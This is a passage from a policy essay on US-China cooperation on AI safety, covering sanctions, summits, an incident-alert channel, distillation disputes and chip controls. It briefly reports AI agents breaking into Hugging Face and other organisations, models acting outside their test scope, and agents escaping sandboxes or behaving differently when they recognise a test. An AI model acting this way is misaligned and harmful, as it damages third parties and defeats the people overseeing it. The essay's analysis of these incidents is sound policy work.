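The penalties also encourage caution. OFAC can impose civil fines for a prohibited dealing even if the offender did not know it was illegal. An institution may therefore be fined for wrongly accepting a paper, but it usually faces no penalty for wrongly rejecting one, even though the rejection harms the authors. A lawyer whose job is to protect the institution has little reason to recommend the narrowest rule the law allows.

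Universities have similar incentives. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Such caution is hard to measure, because universities rarely announce that they have advised professors not to reply to researchers in China. The boycott was unusual because an institution faced visible consequences for excluding people. Chinese researchers have less leverage over a single American university than over a conference that needs thousands of reviewers.

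The IEEE's experience suggests that clearer government advice would help more than promises by individual institutions to be less cautious. OFAC could state whether ordinary peer review is a prohibited service. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, wanted NeurIPS to at least disclose whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. Even an unsuccessful request would have shown researchers which restrictions came from the government and which from the conference.

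Some critics would rather move the NeurIPS Foundation out of the United States. The foundation remains American even when it holds the conference in Sydney. A Swiss or Singaporean foundation would have more freedom over its own rules, but it would have to obey the sanctions and export laws of its new home, and American reviewers and organisers would still have to follow American sanctions wherever they worked.

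## The government dialogue of 2026 and the politics of rivalry

Only governments can change the sanctions and export controls that get in the way of joint research. American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In their separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Official contact on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to Thorbecke's column in The Korea Times.

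Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached one agreement in that time. In November 2024 they agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement covered only that decision, which neither country wanted to hand to a machine, and it required no joint work.

### Three summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The talks did not begin until September.

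Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua described the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry presumably meant the first within the trade consultations, since officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI.

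Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September talks, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). They also negotiate over tariffs and investment, so each has ready access to the other and to his own president. But either side could withhold cooperation on safety to get concessions on other issues. For this reason, Thorbecke thinks the AI talks must be kept separate from the economic contest, and warns against offering chips or tariff cuts in exchange for promises about AI risk.

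After the Washington summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry, however, called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue" (China Daily, 2026, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*). The difference is harmless in the name of a dialogue, but it would matter in the wording of a rule, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and no such system exists yet.

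Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to China, the two sides promised to cooperate more on AI and to write an action plan for stable relations. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

### What is in writing

| Subject | Where it appears | What is unclear |
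|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' accounts of the September summit | Who will take part |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' accounts of the September summit | Which incidents count, who runs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent's prepared speech of 10 November | Whether China has agreed, and to which tests |
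| Keeping AI in general under human control | The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit | What this requires of a developer or an army |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview of 20 November | What counts as "major" and as "involvement" |

The incident channel and the dialogue have the firmest basis, because both governments announced them. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

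The exchange of testing practices is less certain than the incident channel. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Americans "expect" to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech he said the two sides had "agreed" on the incident channel, so he seems to have chosen the weaker "expect" on purpose.

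The military understanding has the weakest basis. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, but the reported remark is about AI in general.

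Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, their armed forces could interpret it very differently. If a commander approves an operation and software then selects a hundred targets, a human was involved in the operation but not in any single strike. Centrum.cz points out that the American government has not explained which level of involvement it considers sufficient. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

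Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. A commander under pressure to decide quickly may accept whatever the machine recommends, in which case a rule requiring only human approval would make little difference. Liao also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Chinese and American experts could write such scenarios together without discussing any real weapon, but neither government has announced plans for this.

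### How an incident alert might work

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Unlike a hotline, which needs only two leaders who want to talk, the channel also needs people who can recognise an AI incident, which is hard to do.

Both American and Chinese AI models have already caused safety incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended scope of their tests.

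If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into an American hospital's network, the company would first have to notice. OpenAI says it learned only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The Chinese company would then report to the Chinese authorities, who would decide whether the incident was serious enough for an alert. An American official would have to receive the alert, understand it and find the hospital. If the governments set a deadline, they would also have to decide whether it ran from the break-in or from the moment the company understood what had happened.

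As late as 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a person close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a lack of time in September and said that the two sides had left specific problems for November. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, and Beijing often signals its views through such accounts.

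Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. It also wanted a common scale of risk, because two governments that disagree about which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control will send each other different alerts. These proposals are more demanding than anything American officials have described in public.

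At a discussion in Washington on 6 October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with much less. Under his "selective sharing", the two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time. This would let the channel open sooner, but a government that can choose what to share will probably leave out the incidents that embarrass it, which may include the most dangerous ones.

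Nobody knows whether either government would send an alert that made it look bad. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, discussed China's response to Covid as a sign that Beijing might withhold information after a major AI incident. The American record also gives some reason for doubt. The public learned of the July attack on Hugging Face because the company chose to disclose it, and its chief executive has written that he sometimes wonders what would have happened if it had not.

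### An exchange of testing practice

Bessent did not say which practices he had in mind. At the October discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that technical experts could compare how they test for loss of control, and how they test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He said they could also discuss how to build an effective sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from real systems.

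These are good subjects for rivals because neither side loses much by helping the other. An American hospital is safer if Chinese sandboxes work, and a Chinese company gains no market share from a better sandbox. The experts would still have to be careful with details, since a full description of how an agent escaped also serves as instructions for escaping. They could describe the type of flaw, such as a network filter that let some requests through, and leave out the exact commands until every affected company had fixed the flaw.

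Sheehan thinks such exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either country. James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, also prefers standards and guidelines. He said arms control was not a suitable model at this stage because the two countries perceive the risks differently and nobody has the data such negotiations require.

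In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the dialogue should go further and next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would mean setting rules rather than exchanging practices, and Trump has little interest in such rules. At Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it", and he has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent's more modest plan is compatible with that position.

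### The round planned for 27 November

The two sides set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, and held online and in-person meetings to prepare the agenda and the list of participants. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place.

It is also unclear whether technical experts have met through the official channel. Published accounts of the September round name He and Bessent and otherwise refer only to "teams". Nobody has announced a meeting between CAISI's testers and those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example. Sheehan hoped the November round would at least turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue, and Chan thought this feasible. Chan also stressed that Chinese institutions need a signal from top leaders before they can take part. The September agreement provides that signal, even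 if the talks have produced little.

Relations had worsened again by early December. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused the United States of breaking the understanding between the two presidents by imposing a series of new restrictions. According to the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, the ministry's list included limits on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, and draft rules on American investment in China. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time, in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

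### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small ones that are almost as good as large ones. American developers have accused Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission, which would let the rivals copy expensive abilities cheaply.

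Such an accusation is difficult to prove in public. An American company can search its records for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions, but it cannot see what the account holders did with the answers. Outsiders cannot see the records. A resemblance between two models is weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by chatbots. A model trained on such text, as DeepSeek V3 was, could sound like ChatGPT even if its developer had never sent ChatGPT a question.

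China has responded that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice and that the attempt to impose one is proof of American technological hegemony, according to the Trivium China Podcast. This response leaves open whether particular companies broke the terms they had accepted, but it fits China's commercial position, because Chinese developers publish most of their models and so have less to lose from copying. China's own draft export controls would let foreigners use its large models through an online service, which is all that distillation requires.

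By 1 December the American Treasury had imposed sanctions on some Chinese AI start-ups and their investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry said the allegations had no factual basis, but did not name the companies or say whether the alleged theft involved distillation. If the Treasury put the companies on the SDN List, NeurIPS's revised rule would also bar their researchers from submitting papers to the conference.

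The dispute has made American models harder to study because it gives their developers an incentive to hide the models' reasoning, which safety researchers want to read. All outside researchers lose access to that reasoning, but a group in San Francisco is more likely to get special access than one in Beijing.

Defences against distillation can also catch people who are only running tests. A researcher in Shanghai who wants to know how often an American model helps with hacking might send it 50,000 prompts from several accounts and save every answer. To the company, this would look much like a competitor gathering training data. The company could tell the two apart if the researcher registered first, but a Chinese institute may not want to tell an American company what it is testing, and the company may refuse to register it.

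### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing so fast that it could threaten humanity, and wanted American developers to slow down so that safety research and regulation could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

Both governments rejected a coordinated slowdown. Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration argued that the United States could not risk slowing down because China was not. China issued a diplomatic statement against it. Global Times questioned Amodei's motives, and an opinion piece in China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

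That phrase has a reasonable argument behind it. Anthropic has some of the strongest closed models in the world, and cheap Chinese models are among its main competitors. If every developer slowed down at once, the leading companies would keep their lead. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A Chinese official who believed that figure would see a pause as a request to stop just before catching up.

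But the profit motive does not explain everything, and a self-interested person can still be right about a danger. A company that slows down also gives up sales, and Altman and Musk compete with Anthropic. Anthropic had already written in June that slowing development "would likely be a good thing", while admitting that a pause would be extraordinarily hard to enforce. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns until developers share a standard of safety.

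Chinese officials take much the same danger seriously. During the same debate, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk. In it he discussed some threats to humanity's existence and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy. In the same month, TC260 released its latest framework, in which it warned that AI may improve itself in ways people can't control. Schaefer argues that Beijing accepts that the risk is real but not that China's own progress is the problem.

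This matters for technical work because a coordinated slowdown would require each side to verify that the other had limited its training runs, and engineers have not finished developing a way to do that. As long as Washington cites China to justify not slowing down, and Beijing regards the proposal as an American trick, neither government has much reason to fund research on verification. Others may also mistake scientists who propose this research for supporters of a pause, even though the same methods could check far more modest promises.

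### "Dangerous" models and the chip restrictions

Ten days after promising an exchange of testing practices, Bessent described Chinese AI models as "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. He told CNBC that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Straits Times' report of the interview does not mention a particular model or attack.

The weak safeguards that CAISI and AISI found in Kimi K3 give him some support. But the leading American models were much more capable in the same tests, and the best-documented break-ins of the summer involved American models. Models from both countries appear to be dangerous in somewhat different ways. Chinese open-weight models are easier to misuse, while the strongest American models can do more harm if they escape control or an attacker gets past their filters.

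The word could make the promised exchange harder. Suppose engineers at Moonshot AI discovered that a simple change to a prompt made Kimi K3 ignore its safety training. They might be willing to describe the flaw to American testers, who could check whether other models have it. But after Bessent's interview, they would have to consider whether an American official might use the flaw as evidence against their company, or against Chinese AI in general. American engineers would have a similar worry if Chinese state media covered OpenAI's incidents the same way.

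The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, between Bessent's speech and his interview and three days before the Shenzhen summit. The new limits also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that Chinese buyers could obtain with a licence, and that they were ordering few because China was trying to build its own. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

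American officials regard chips as the main thing that keeps China behind. They have a practical reason to restrict rentals as well as sales, since a company that cannot buy a chip could otherwise use the same chip in another country. But testing the safety of a large model also takes advanced chips. A Chinese university might want to rent computers in Singapore to measure how much retraining would remove Kimi K3's safeguards. Depending on how the Commerce Department defines its limits, that research could be restricted even though the result would help defenders everywhere.

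The department could exempt safety tests, but the owner of the data centre would have to know that the customer was not training a new model instead. A trustworthy way to show what a set of chips did, without revealing the model, would help, and Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of verification mechanism relatively suitable for joint research. They consider a shared computing cluster riskier, and it now looks less realistic because American officials would have to offer Chinese researchers computing power that they have just made harder to rent.

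### Limits on travel

Researchers who cannot exchange data or unpublished code can sometimes visit each other instead, but both countries have made travel harder. American visa restrictions have already reduced contact between universities.

On 30 November, the US State Department, Department of Homeland Security and Trade Representative jointly warned companies that new Chinese regulations could prevent some managers and employees from entering or leaving China (Sky News Arabia (2026)). China's commerce ministry called the warning a smear and said that companies which obeyed the law had nothing to worry about.

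The warning is about business disputes, such as when a company breaks Chinese law by obeying American sanctions, and does not mention academics or safety researchers. But many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for companies that refuse to serve sanctioned Chinese organisations. A lawyer at such a company might well advise a safety researcher to join a workshop in Shanghai by video. Video would be enough for a presentation, but not for a project that requires reading records that cannot leave the building.

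### Containment or technology transfer

Many people in Beijing suspect that safety talks are a way to contain China. Yuyuan Tantian said so before the September round, although it was more hopeful afterwards. Xi made a similar point in July when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", though he also said that AI must always remain under human control. China would rather discuss the rules in a larger group and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

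The best evidence for this suspicion is what American officials do and say alongside the talks. They tightened the chip restrictions in the week of a summit, and Bessent presented American technological leadership as a safety measure. If keeping China behind counts as safety, a Chinese negotiator can hardly be sure that the next safety proposal has a different aim. Former American officials also told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade Americans that talking to China is worthwhile, but a Chinese reader could take this argument as an admission that the talks are partly for gathering intelligence.

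Containment is plainly part of American policy, but the dialogue adds little to it. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit a Chinese model, and Trump turned down the one proposal that might have led to a shared slowdown. The United States restricted chip exports for years before the talks began and could go on doing so without them.

Many people in Washington suspect the opposite, that China wants safety cooperation to acquire American technology. They can point to the accusations of distillation and the Treasury's sanctions for theft of trade secrets, though the public evidence for both is incomplete. RAND's more general objection is that some safety techniques make models more useful, so a Chinese developer could gain from joint research without stealing anything.

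None of that evidence comes from the official talks. A company can distil a model without a dialogue between governments, and it would learn little about building models from an alert that an agent had escaped. The suspicion is more serious for the exchange of testing practice, because testers have to know how to get the best performance out of a model. It would be more serious still if the two sides began testing unreleased models together, which neither has proposed.

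The two suspicions lead to different objections. A Chinese negotiator who fears containment will resist shared thresholds, since they can become a reason to block a model, but has less reason to resist exchanging techniques. An American negotiator who fears technology transfer will accept thresholds but resist sharing techniques. Incident alerts are the only practical cooperation that both governments have put in writing, perhaps because they require neither.
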